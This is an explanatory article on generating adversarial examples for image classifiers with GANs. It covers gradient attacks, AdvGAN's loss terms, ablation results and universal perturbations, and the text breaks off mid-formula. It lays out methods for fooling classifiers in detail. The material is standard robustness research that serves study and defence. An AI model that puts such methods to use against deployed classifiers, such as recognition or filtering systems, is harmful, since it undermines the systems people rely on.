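# Generating adversarial examples with GANs

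## What is an adversarial example, and what does a GAN add?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, then labelled the panda a gibbon. The pattern changed no pixel by more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and the two photographs look the same to a person.

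A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that learn together to produce new data resembling a training set, such as new faces from a collection of faces. Here "adversarial" refers to the contest between the two networks rather than an attack. Since about 2017, researchers have used GANs to make adversarial examples, hoping for inputs that fool a classifier and still look like ordinary data, though these two goals can conflict.

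### The classifier, the oracle and the attacker

The model under attack is the target classifier, f. It takes an input x, usually an image in this literature, and returns one of K labels. To say that f is wrong, we need a true label to compare its output with. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines this label using an oracle o, a function that returns the true label of any image that looks realistic to people. The oracle represents human judgement, which the experiments measured by the majority vote of five paid online workers, who could also answer that an image belonged to no class. On ordinary handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the vote matched the known label 99.6% of the time. The restriction to realistic images matters because static that nobody would take for a picture of anything has no true label,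 so f cannot be wrong about it.

An untargeted attack succeeds if f assigns x any wrong label, so that f(x) ≠ o(x), while a targeted attack succeeds only if f assigns the particular wrong label t that the attacker wants, so that f(x) = t. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples* that untargeted attacks are easier, because more labels count as success, and that the distinction disappears when there are only two classes. The attack success rate is the share of generated examples that f misclassifies or, in a targeted attack, assigns to t.

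Attackers also differ in what they know. In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the classifier, including its architecture and weights, and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how the classifier's output responds to a small change in each pixel. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the resulting labels or confidence scores, sometimes with a limit on the number of queries. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) adds a semi-white-box setting, which suits generators because the attack needs the classifier's gradients only while the generator is being trained. Someone must still have the weights for that training, so the attack requires no less access overall than a white-box attack.

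A black-box attacker can also rely on transfer, where an adversarial example made to fool one classifier also fools another. The attacker trains a substitute model and attacks it, hoping the same examples will fool the target. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, has separate headings for white-box evasion attacks, black-box evasion attacks and transferability.

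### Two formal sets

Most papers require an adversarial example to be close to some known input. They measure closeness with an $L_p$ norm of the difference $v$ between the two images, $\|v\|_p = (\sum_i |v_i|^p)^{1/p}$. The $L_2$ norm is Euclidean distance, $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value, and $L_0$ is the number of changed pixels.

Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of realistic images, $\mathcal{T}$ a set of labelled test images within it, and ε a small bound. Song and colleagues define the perturbation-based adversarial examples as

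$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid \exists x' \in \mathcal{T}:\ \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \ \wedge\ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \ne f(x)\}.$$

In words: some test image x′ lies within ε of x, f labels x′ correctly, people would give both images the same label, and f gets x wrong. The unrestricted adversarial examples need much less:

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \ne f(x)\}.$$

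$\mathcal{A}_u$ contains $\mathcal{A}_p$ because the conditions for $\mathcal{A}_p$ include o(x) ≠ f(x), which is the only condition a realistic x must meet to be in $\mathcal{A}_u$. But some examples in $\mathcal{A}_u$ are not in $\mathcal{A}_p$. For instance, an attacker could make a new stop sign, smaller than usual and in an odd font, that drivers recognise but f does not. If no photograph in $\mathcal{T}$ is within ε of it, the sign belongs only to $\mathcal{A}_u$.

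$\mathcal{A}_u$ is broad enough to include ordinary errors, such as a test photograph that f misclassifies with no attacker involved. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer to define an adversarial example by intent, as any input an attacker designed to cause an error, whether or not it is near a known input.

The norm bound also provides the true label. If x is very close to an image with a known label, an experimenter can assume that o(x) is the same without asking a person to check. A fully synthesised example, a complete input that a generator makes from noise, has no such reference image, so a person has to look at it to label it.

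### Three gradient-based attacks

Gradient-based attacks are the standard way to find members of $\mathcal{A}_p$. They use the classifier's gradients to compute a new perturbation for each input. In the formulas below, L is the loss used to train f, θ are the weights of f, and y is the true label.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

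The sign of the gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, and FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget ε in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this works because networks behave almost linearly, so many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

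Each step has size α, and the projection Π then moves the result back into the allowed region x + $\mathcal{S}$, typically all images within ε of x in the $L_\infty$ norm. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do significantly better.

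The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, drops the fixed budget and looks for the smallest change δ that works:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\ -\kappa\right), \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

Here $Z_i$ is the classifier's raw score for class i, so the second term falls as the score of the target class t rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and it stops falling once t leads by the margin κ. The constant c sets how much failing to fool f counts relative to distorting the image, and a binary search finds its value.

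The constant c sets a balance of the kind needed in every GAN attack that adds two losses. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that their attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and always succeeded with c above 1 but produced larger distortions. They could search for a good value for each image, whereas a generator is usually trained with one set of loss weights for the whole dataset.

### The GAN game

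Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other. The generator G turns a latent vector z, which is random noise, into an input G(z). The discriminator D takes an input and returns the probability that it came from the real data and not from G. They play for the value

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

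D raises V by giving real data scores near 1 and generated data scores near 0. G lowers V by producing samples that D scores highly. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs describes the minimisation as an outer loop and the maximisation as an inner loop. This makes the objective bilevel, since what G minimises depends on D's solution.

The inner problem has an exact answer. Write $p_g$ for the distribution of the generator's samples. For a fixed G the best discriminator is

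$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)},$$

because a·log(y) + b·log(1 − y) peaks at y = a/(a + b). Putting D* back into V leaves the generator with −log 4 + 2·JSD($p_{\text{data}}$ ‖ $p_g$), where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a measure of the difference between two distributions that reaches zero only when they are equal. The game therefore bottoms out at −log 4, and only when the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly. At that point D answers ½ to everything.

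In practice, nobody solves the inner problem fully. Goodfellow and colleagues instead alternate k updates of D with one update of G, using k = 1 in their experiments. Early in training, G's samples are poor and D classifies them as fake with high confidence, so log(1 − D(G(z))) is nearly flat and gives G almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore train G to maximise log D(G(z)), which has the same fixed point but gives a much stronger gradient. G can also lose variety by mapping many values of z to the same output if it is trained too long without updating D.

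Three GAN variants come up repeatedly in work on adversarial examples. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (Mirza and Osindero, 2014) introduces the conditional GAN, which also gives both networks a class label so that a user can choose what to generate, such as a 7. *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (Odena, Olah and Shlens, 2016) introduces the AC-GAN, in which the discriminator also predicts the class and the generator learns to make samples whose intended class the discriminator can recover. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaces the discriminator's probability with a "critic" that estimates how much work it would take to move one distribution onto the other. This quantity still yields a usable gradient where the original discriminator saturates.

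### What a norm bound misses

Researchers treat a change with a small norm as one that nobody would notice, and they have mostly accepted this assumption without testing it. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, looked at 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks, half of those because other papers had.

The norm is an imperfect stand-in for similarity. A slight rotation or shift of a photograph is almost invisible but produces a large norm, while two images from different categories can lie very close together, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes. The second failure is the bigger problem because $\mathcal{A}_p$ assumes that an image keeps its label after a small change. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies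 these cases, in which a bounded change alters the oracle's label but not the model's prediction.

An experiment by Sen and colleagues makes it unlikely that a better choice of p would fix this. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change to a picture of a panda, a macaw or a cat, and stopped when they first noticed a difference; 42 of the 68 passed the attention checks. Two of the conditions changed 288 values in the red channel, all by the same amount, so at any given strength every p-norm gave both changes the same size. The median participant noticed the change at a strength of 62 on the 0–255 scale when the values were scattered at random over the cat picture, and at 37 when they were gathered around the cat's eyes. No choice of p can explain that gap, because p-norms don't depend on where in the picture a change falls.

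An attacker may not need an input that is close to an original. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automated copyright filter. Viewers will tolerate obvious cropping, so the change has to preserve the content but need not be subtle. Other attackers need only what Gilmer and colleagues call a non-suspicious input, which is anything a person would accept as real. Such an input has no original, so a norm can't be used to measure its distance from one.

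A discriminator can score an input without comparing it to the original, which is the main reason to expect it to do better than a norm. It also learns from data what real images look like. In principle, it can penalise speckle across a smooth sky, which a norm may let through, and accept a slightly shifted photograph, which a norm would reject. Xiao and colleagues use a discriminator for similar reasons, to get more perceptual realism than simple pixel distances encourage.

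The evidence on learned judges is mixed, though, and most of it concerns learned distances between two images rather than discriminators. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.94 between people's perception of adversarial changes and LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal features of a neural network. Sen and colleagues found that a deep-network distance did not match their participants' perception, and that the 3-norm came closest of the measures they tried. Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement, since a measure can rank attacks in roughly the right order and still fail to predict when a person will notice a particular change. Learned distances can also be attacked. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) describes changes that people cannot see and that often reverse a metric's result. A discriminator may be vulnerable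 too, since it is also a neural network and the generator is trained specifically to get past it.

An ordinary discriminator separates real examples from generated ones without checking their labels. If a generator is meant to draw an 8 that f classifies as a 3, but draws a convincing 3 instead, the discriminator will accept it. The realism loss (written $L_{\text{GAN}}$ when a discriminator supplies it) therefore does not keep o(x) unchanged, so designs that start from noise need another way to control the class, such as a conditional GAN or an AC-GAN.

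### Three designs

The most direct way to use a GAN for an attack is to train a perturbation generator, a network that takes a real input x and outputs a small change G(x), so that f misclassifies x + G(x) while D compares the result with real data. AdvGAN, by Xiao and colleagues, works this way. A second approach, used by Song and colleagues, is to leave an ordinary trained GAN unchanged and search its latent vectors for a z such that f misclassifies G(z). The third is to retrain the GAN, adding to its realism loss a misclassification loss, $L_{\text{adv}}$, that falls as f is more thoroughly fooled, until G turns fresh noise into adversarial samples without a search. Searching and retraining both produce fully synthesised examples, which belong to $\mathcal{A}_u$ and usually not to $\mathcal{A}_p$. A search uses a generator that has already been trained against D, whereas a perturbation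 generator or a retrained GAN must learn to fool D and f at the same time, with the same weights.

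## How does a GAN learn to perturb an input?

In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, which slightly predates AdvGAN, Baluja and Fischer (2017) trained networks to turn a digit into an adversarial version of itself, with a penalty on the $L_2$ distance between the two. Working independently, Xiao and colleagues included a discriminator in AdvGAN, so that the outputs of its perturbation generator, G, have to pass for real data as well as stay close to the original. *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025) still builds on AdvGAN's loss. Researchers disagree about how much the discriminator contributes.

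### One training step

The target classifier f is already trained and its weights stay fixed, while the generator G and discriminator D learn together. Suppose the attacker wants f to label every digit an 8, and takes a batch of MNIST images x (Xiao and colleagues used batches of 128).

1. G takes each x and outputs G(x), an array of the same shape that holds the amount to add to each pixel. Adding the two gives x + G(x).
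2. D scores the originals and the perturbed images, and an update to D's weights moves the two sets of scores further apart.
3. With D now fixed, x + G(x) goes to both D and f. D returns a realism score and f returns a score for each class. These outputs and the size of G(x) determine three losses.
4. The gradients of the three losses go back to G, whose weights change to reduce the weighted sum.

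Xiao and colleagues specify the game between G and D but not the order of the updates. *AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019) gives the algorithm for a close variant, which updates D once and then G once on each batch of images. *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016), whose architecture AdvGAN borrows from, alternates updates in the same way.

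The last step is easier to see in symbols. Write $x_A$ for x + G(x) and $\theta_G$ for the weights of G. For one image, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\theta_G} L = \left(\frac{\partial G(x)}{\partial \theta_G}\right)^{\!\top} \left[\nabla_{x_A} L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\, \nabla_{x_A} L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\, \nabla_{G(x)} L_{\text{hinge}}\right].$$

Each term in the square brackets has the shape of an image. The first is backpropagated through f and gives the direction to change each pixel to bring the classifier's output closer to 8. The second is backpropagated through D and gives the direction that would make the image more realistic. The third shrinks the whole perturbation if it is too large. G receives only the sum, so where the gradients from f and D have opposite signs at a pixel, the larger one determines the direction of the change.

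PGD also computes a gradient through f, but it uses the gradient to change the pixels of one image, while AdvGAN uses it to update G's weights. What G learns from one digit can therefore help it perturb others. After training, G produces a perturbation in a single pass without access to f, which makes the attack semi-white-box.

G takes an image and outputs an array of the same shape, so Xiao and colleagues took their network designs from image-to-image translation, which turns sketches into photographs or horses into zebras. One of their two sources is *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017). Its generator shrinks the image with convolutions, passes it through a stack of residual blocks and enlarges it again. Its discriminator classifies overlapping patches of the image as real or fake, so it detects odd texture, such as speckle, well but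 cannot check how distant parts of the image fit together.

G's input does not include the target class, so a generator trained to make the classifier output 8 cannot target another digit. An attacker who wants to target any of the ten digits has to train ten generators. Baluja and Fischer did this for MNIST, training one network for each target digit.

### The three terms of the loss

The full objective is

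$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta L_{\text{hinge}},$$

where α and β set the importance of the second and third terms relative to the first. G minimises L and D maximises it, which gives the problem the bilevel form of an ordinary GAN.

The misclassification loss is

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \ell_f(x + G(x),\, t),$$

where $\ell_f$ is the loss used to train f, typically cross-entropy, and t is the target class. It is small when f confidently assigns t to the perturbed image. For an untargeted attack, G instead maximises the loss on the true label.

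The realism loss is the original GAN objective with x + G(x) in place of a sample made from noise:

$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log(1 - D(x + G(x))).$$

The third term limits the size of the perturbation:

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max(0,\ \|G(x)\|_2 - c).$$

The penalty is zero when the perturbation's $L_2$ norm is below c, and above c it grows in proportion to the excess. The limit is soft, since G can exceed it if the other two loss terms fall by enough to offset the penalty.

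The hinge loss, which limits the size of G(x), is still needed alongside D. D scores one image at a time and never compares x + G(x) with x, so nothing in $L_{\text{GAN}}$ requires the output to resemble the particular digit that went in. Isola and colleagues ran into this problem when turning label maps of streets into photographs. When their discriminator was not given the input, the generator produced nearly the same picture every time, and a segmentation network labelled only 22% of its pixels correctly. Adding a distance term to the loss raised that to 64%. AdvGAN is less exposed to this failure because it adds G(x) to x and so starts from the right image, but only the hinge loss keeps the output close to x. The hinge loss is also the main safeguard for the true label. Xiao and colleagues say that the real data for D come from the original class, but D does not take a label as input.

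In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues replaced two of these formulas. For $L_{\text{adv}}$ they used the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner,

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x_A)_i - Z(x_A)_t,\ 0\right),$$

where $Z_i$ is again the raw score of class i and the required lead κ is zero. (Xiao and colleagues print κ where Carlini and Wagner have −κ. At zero the two agree, but with a positive κ the printed version would stop rewarding G before the target class had won.)

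Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives and found that cross-entropy performed worst. They argue that no single weight for it works throughout a search, because its gradient is tiny near the original image and much larger near an adversarial one. This objection also matters for AdvGAN, because it uses the same α and β for every image.

For the realism loss they used the least-squares version from Mao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*. With 1 as the label for real data and 0 for generated data, D minimises

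$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x (D(x) - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\, D(x + G(x))^2,$$

and G minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x (D(x + G(x)) - 1)^2.$$

Under the logarithmic loss, a generated image that D already scores as real gives G almost no gradient, even if the image is still far from the real data. The squared loss is flat at only one point, so it still gives G a gradient for such an image. Mao and colleagues report that the squared loss makes training more stable and improves the images.

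### A worked example

Suppose an attacker wants f to label a handwritten 3 as an 8, and f has only three classes: 3, 5 and 8. Let α = 2, β = 1 and c = 2. These values are illustrative, as Xiao and colleagues do not give theirs. The table shows the image at two moments in training, before and after 8 becomes the highest-scoring class.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score for 3 (true class) | 4.0 | 2.8 |
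| Score for 5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Score for 8 (target class) | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| D(x + G(x)) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Norm of G(x) | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| $L_{\text{adv}}$ | 1.5 | 0 |
| $L_{\text{GAN}}$ (G's least-squares loss) | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| $L_{\text{hinge}}$ | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| L | 2.16 | 1.16 |

Initially, the target class scores 2.5 and the highest score among the other classes is 4.0, so the margin loss is 1.5. The realism loss is ½(0.6 − 1)² = 0.08, and the perturbation exceeds its limit by 0.5. The total loss is 1.5 + 2 × 0.08 + 0.5 = 2.16.

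Afterward, the score for 8 is higher by 0.3. The margin is negative, so the maximum in the formula is zero. D now rates the image as less real and the perturbation is larger, which together add 0.5 to the loss, but the misclassification term falls by 1.5, so the total loss falls by 1.0.

From here on, this image contributes nothing to the gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$, so it affects further updates only through the realism and size terms. Suppose these updates bring the norm down to 2.6 and D's score up to 0.5, and f's scores for 3 and 8 move to 2.9 and 3.0. L falls from 1.16 to 0.85 even though the 8's lead has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.1. If the score for 3 rises above the score for 8 again, the margin loss becomes positive and its gradient pushes to restore the 8's lead. With κ = 0, training therefore tends to leave successful examples just on the wrong side of f's decision boundary.

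Cross-entropy, by contrast, falls from 1.74 to 0.63 on the same scores when the 8 becomes the highest-scoring class, and minimizing it keeps increasing the 8's lead, even when that worsens the other two terms. An attacker who wants confident mistakes can get the same effect from the margin loss by requiring a positive lead.

The example also shows how training can fail. If α and β are too large, the terms that reward realism and small perturbations outweigh the margin loss everywhere, and G minimizes the total loss by outputting a zero perturbation. The hinge loss is then zero, and D has no difference to detect because the perturbed image is identical to x. Something close to this seems to have happened when Lu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack*, reran AdvGAN on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. On three of five classifiers,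 accuracy did not change (ResNet18 stayed at 94.0%), and the perturbed images were almost identical to the originals according to the similarity scores. On the other two, accuracy fell to 16.0% and 10.8%. Lu and colleagues attribute AdvGAN's troubles to the difficulty of making a GAN converge. Poorly balanced weights would produce the same symptom, and their results don't distinguish between the two causes.

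### Success on undefended classifiers

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN on MNIST, which has small greyscale digits; CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten classes; and 100 larger photographs, each 299 pixels square. The organisers of a 2017 attack competition had released the larger photographs as part of an ImageNet-compatible set.

Every perturbation had to stay within an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.3 on MNIST, 8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on the photographs. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so 0.3 is nearly a third of the way from black to white. The 8 is on the 0–255 scale, and *AI-GAN* (2020) writes the same bound as 8/255. That is about 0.03, so the bound on MNIST is roughly ten times looser than the one on CIFAR-10.

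The hinge cannot enforce any of these bounds, because it limits the $L_2$ norm, not the $L_\infty$ norm, and the limit is soft. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 stays within an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.3 but gives an $L_2$ norm of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, while changing one pixel by slightly more than 0.3 breaks the bound with an $L_2$ norm barely above 0.3. Enforcing the bounds requires a separate step, such as clipping G(x), which Xiao and colleagues do not describe.

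These are the semi-white-box success rates in the published paper, with each classifier's accuracy on unmodified test images for comparison.

| Dataset | Target classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Model A | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| MNIST | Model B | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| MNIST | Model C | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 92.4% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-34 | 95.0% | 99.3% |

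Models A, B and C are small convolutional networks, and C has the architecture that Carlini and Wagner attacked. Mangla and colleagues list AdvGAN's result on model C as 97.9%, but that is the published figure for model A.

AdvGAN fooled Inception v3, a much larger classifier, on all 100 photographs. Each photograph had its own randomly chosen wrong class as the target. Xiao and colleagues do not explain how they did this with a generator that has no input for the target, so it is unclear whether one network produced all 100 examples.

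The rates are high, but none of these classifiers had any defence, and Carlini and Wagner's image-by-image search had already reached 100% on undefended MNIST classifiers. AdvGAN's contribution is a single trained network that can come close to that rate on digits it has not seen, without a new search for each one.

### Why did a realism term make the attack stronger?

Xiao and colleagues tested what each part of the loss contributes by training G on MNIST with parts removed and the pixel bound kept at 0.3.

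| Loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| $L_{\text{adv}} + \lVert G(x)\rVert_2$ | 86.2% |
| $L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{hinge}}$ | 91.1% |
| Full loss, with D | 98.3% |

They do not name the classifier, but the last figure matches model C. The first loss is modeled on Baluja and Fischer's and uses a plain penalty on the norm instead of both the discriminator and the hinge.

The first gain, of 4.9 points, comes from the hinge penalizing only the part of the perturbation's size above c, whereas the plain penalty applies to all of it. G can therefore perturb an input by up to c without penalty.

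The second gain, of 7.2 points, is odd. D rewards G for making images that resemble ordinary digits, and f gets 99% of ordinary digits right. One would expect the extra demand to cost some success. In fact, if training always found the best possible G, adding D could never improve on the other two terms taken together. Let $G_1$ be the generator that minimises $L_{\text{adv}} + \beta L_{\text{hinge}}$, and $G_2$ the one that minimises the full loss. Then

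$$L_{\text{adv}}(G_2) + \beta L_{\text{hinge}}(G_2) \ \ge\ L_{\text{adv}}(G_1) + \beta L_{\text{hinge}}(G_1),$$

simply because $G_1$ is the minimiser of that sum. So the gain must come from something the idealised picture leaves out.

One possible explanation is that $G_2$ uses larger perturbations than $G_1$, which could lower its misclassification loss while raising its hinge loss. The bound of 0.3 on each pixel would easily allow this, and Xiao and colleagues do not report the $L_2$ norms for the three losses.

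The discriminator D may also help train the generator. The margin loss provides no gradient for images that already fool the classifier f, while D still does. A generator that has to keep its outputs digit-like may learn changes that work on new digits as well as on the training set. These effects would improve learning, but they would not show that realistic perturbations are inherently better at fooling classifiers.

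The differences in the ablation may simply come from tuning. Baluja and Fischer found that reducing only the weight on the distance penalty, from 0.010 to 0.001, raised one network's success rate from 69.1% to 95.9%, though the digits became visibly less faithful to the originals. That 26.8-point increase is more than twice the whole spread in the ablation. The comparison is imperfect because Xiao and colleagues also capped every pixel change, which limits how much a looser penalty can raise the success rate. Still, the formula they give for the plain penalty has a weight of 1, and they do not mention trying others.

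If the rates come from MNIST's 10,000 test digits, the choice of test images cannot explain a gap of 7 points. Differences between training runs might explain some of it, but Xiao and colleagues give only one figure for each loss. They also did not report a run with D but no hinge, which would have shown whether D is enough on its own. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the comparison with the plain penalty as preliminary, which seems fair. The ablation is decent evidence that the full loss worked better in this particular set-up, but it is weak evidence about why.

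Later attempts to remove the discriminator have not reproduced the gain. Merrigan and Smeaton (2021), in *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition*, adapted AdvGAN++ to faces and trained it with and without D. Removing D cut each epoch from 20 minutes to 15, but the success rate against the face recogniser used in training stayed at 0.98. They also found that D scored both modified and unmodified images at about 0.5, and concluded that G was learning nothing from it. That inference is shaky, because D should also output 0.5 once G has learned to fool it completely.

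D may still affect what kind of perturbation G learns, even where the headline success rate is the same with and without it. In the paper's own table, when the images were blurred before recognition, a very basic defence, the success rate was 0.87 for the generator trained with D and 0.59 for the one trained without it. The paper also reports that results without D deteriorated quickly as the allowed pixel changes grew.

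Lu and colleagues argue more generally against the discriminator. They say that a small enough perturbation will escape human notice anyway, and that fooling D doesn't show that people can't tell the images apart. Their generator has no discriminator and did better than AdvGAN on most of the classifiers they tried, but it also has a different architecture and attacks f's internal features, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of D. Their argument is persuasive for a bound like 0.01 on a photograph, but much less so for 0.3 on MNIST, where the bound permits plainly visible changes and something else has to discourage the ugly ones.

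The discriminator matters far more when nothing keeps the output close to an original. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (2020) reports an ablation on a generator that writes whole film reviews to fool a sentiment classifier. Removing the discriminators raised attack success slightly, from 90.2% to 94.1% on one dataset, but the share of valid texts fell from 75% to 15%. Without them, the easiest way to get a positive review classified as negative was to add words like "bad", which made human readers take it as negative too.

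## How have later perturbation generators changed the design?

AdvGAN's generator takes only an image as input, is trained against a discriminator for one target class, and produces its perturbation in a single pass. Other generators, including some that predate AdvGAN, differ on each of these points. Researchers usually changed several of them at once and reported only the final success rates, so readers can often tell that a new design did better but not which change was responsible.

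### Training without a discriminator

Baluja and Fischer had no discriminator, but part of their loss did a similar job. Write g(x) for the altered image, and let f return a probability for each class. They minimised

$$\beta\, L_2\big(g(x),\, x\big) + L_2\big(f(g(x)),\ r(f(x), t)\big).$$

The first term keeps the image close to the original. In the second, the reranking function r takes f's output on the original image, raises the target class to α times the highest probability (α = 1.5 in the MNIST experiments), and rescales the result to sum to one. Suppose f gives a handwritten 3 a probability of 0.80 for 3, 0.15 for 8 and 0.05 for 7, and the target is 7. The new value for 7 is 1.5 × 0.80 = 1.20, so after rescaling, g is trained to make f output 0.56 for 7, 0.37 for 3 and 0.07 for 8. This trains g to leave 3 in second place, whereas a loss based only on the probability of 7 would train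 it to remove every trace of the 3.

It mostly worked as intended. Across three architectures and three values of β, the classifier ranked the original class second for between 91.7% and 97.5% of the successful examples. The changes tended to darken light patches of the strokes and left the background empty, without the speckle that some earlier attacks added.

The distance term is still only a penalty, so nothing guarantees that a particular perturbation will be small. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced it with a rule. They multiplied the generator's output by

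$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\|G(x)\|_p}\right),$$

which halves a perturbation of twice the permitted size and leaves a small enough one alone. The loss then needs no size term, and with no discriminator either there is nothing to balance. For an untargeted attack on one image it is just

$$-\log H(f(\hat{x}),\, y),$$

where H is cross-entropy, y is the true label and x̂ is the perturbed image, clipped to valid pixel values. The logarithm divides the gradient of H by H itself. That matters most at the start, when f is confidently right and both H and its gradient are close to zero, because the ratio stays at a useful size.

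Poursaeed and colleagues also tried adding a discriminator's loss to the fooling loss for one kind of perturbation and got worse results, though they give no figures. Xiao and colleagues got a 7-point gain from their discriminator on MNIST, but they allowed much larger perturbations (up to 0.3, whereas Poursaeed and colleagues mostly used a limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale, or about 0.04). Smaller perturbations leave a discriminator less to detect. Poursaeed and colleagues also measured only how often the perturbations changed f's output, and did not test the images on viewers. A discriminator could lower that rate and still make the images look better.

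### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes f's output when added to almost any image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built these patterns by adding up perturbations computed for individual images. Poursaeed and colleagues used nearly the same generator set-up to make both image-specific and universal perturbations, changing the generator's input. Given an image, the generator outputs a perturbation for that image. For a universal perturbation, the input is one fixed array of random noise, so the output is the same pattern for every image, and training adjusts the weights until that pattern works on as many images as possible.

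They reported the fooling rate, which is the share of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images on which f's prediction changes. All perturbation sizes are on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Target classifier | Universal, $L_2$ ≤ 2000 | Universal, $L_\infty$ ≤ 10 | Per image, $L_\infty$ ≤ 7 | Per image, $L_\infty$ ≤ 10 | Per image, $L_\infty$ ≤ 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93.9% | 83.7% | 66.9% | 80.8% | 88.5% |
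| VGG-19 | 94.9% | 80.1% | 68.4% | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| Inception-v3 | – | 82.7% | 85.3% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.5% | – | – | – | – |

An $L_2$ norm of 2000 amounts to a typical change of about 5 per value in a colour image 224 pixels square, which has about 150,000 values. This limit does not cap the change to any single pixel, and the pattern for VGG-16 had a bird-like shape in one corner. Under the $L_\infty$ limit, the generator spread the change over the whole image.

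These universal patterns beat those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in four of the five comparisons on the same classifier. The exception was ResNet-152, where the older method reached 88.5%.

In the table, the per-image generator did worse than the universal pattern on VGG-16 with a limit of 10, scoring 80.8% against 83.7%. A per-image generator could ignore its input and output the universal pattern every time, so the best one would never do worse. Training evidently did not find the best generator, and a similar shortfall may also explain AdvGAN's puzzling ablation. Adapting to each image helped far more in targeted attacks. Over ten randomly chosen target classes on Inception-v3, the per-image generators succeeded 89.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the universal patterns.

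A fixed noise array yields only one pattern, so *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) trains a generator to produce as many as an attacker wants. The generator G turns a latent vector z of ten random numbers into a universal perturbation δ, and its last layer caps every pixel change at 10. The frozen target classifier replaces the discriminator, because an ordinary discriminator would have had to compare G's output with a collection of real universal perturbations, which the researchers did not have.

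The loss has two terms. The fooling term is

$$L_f = -\log(1 - q'_c),$$

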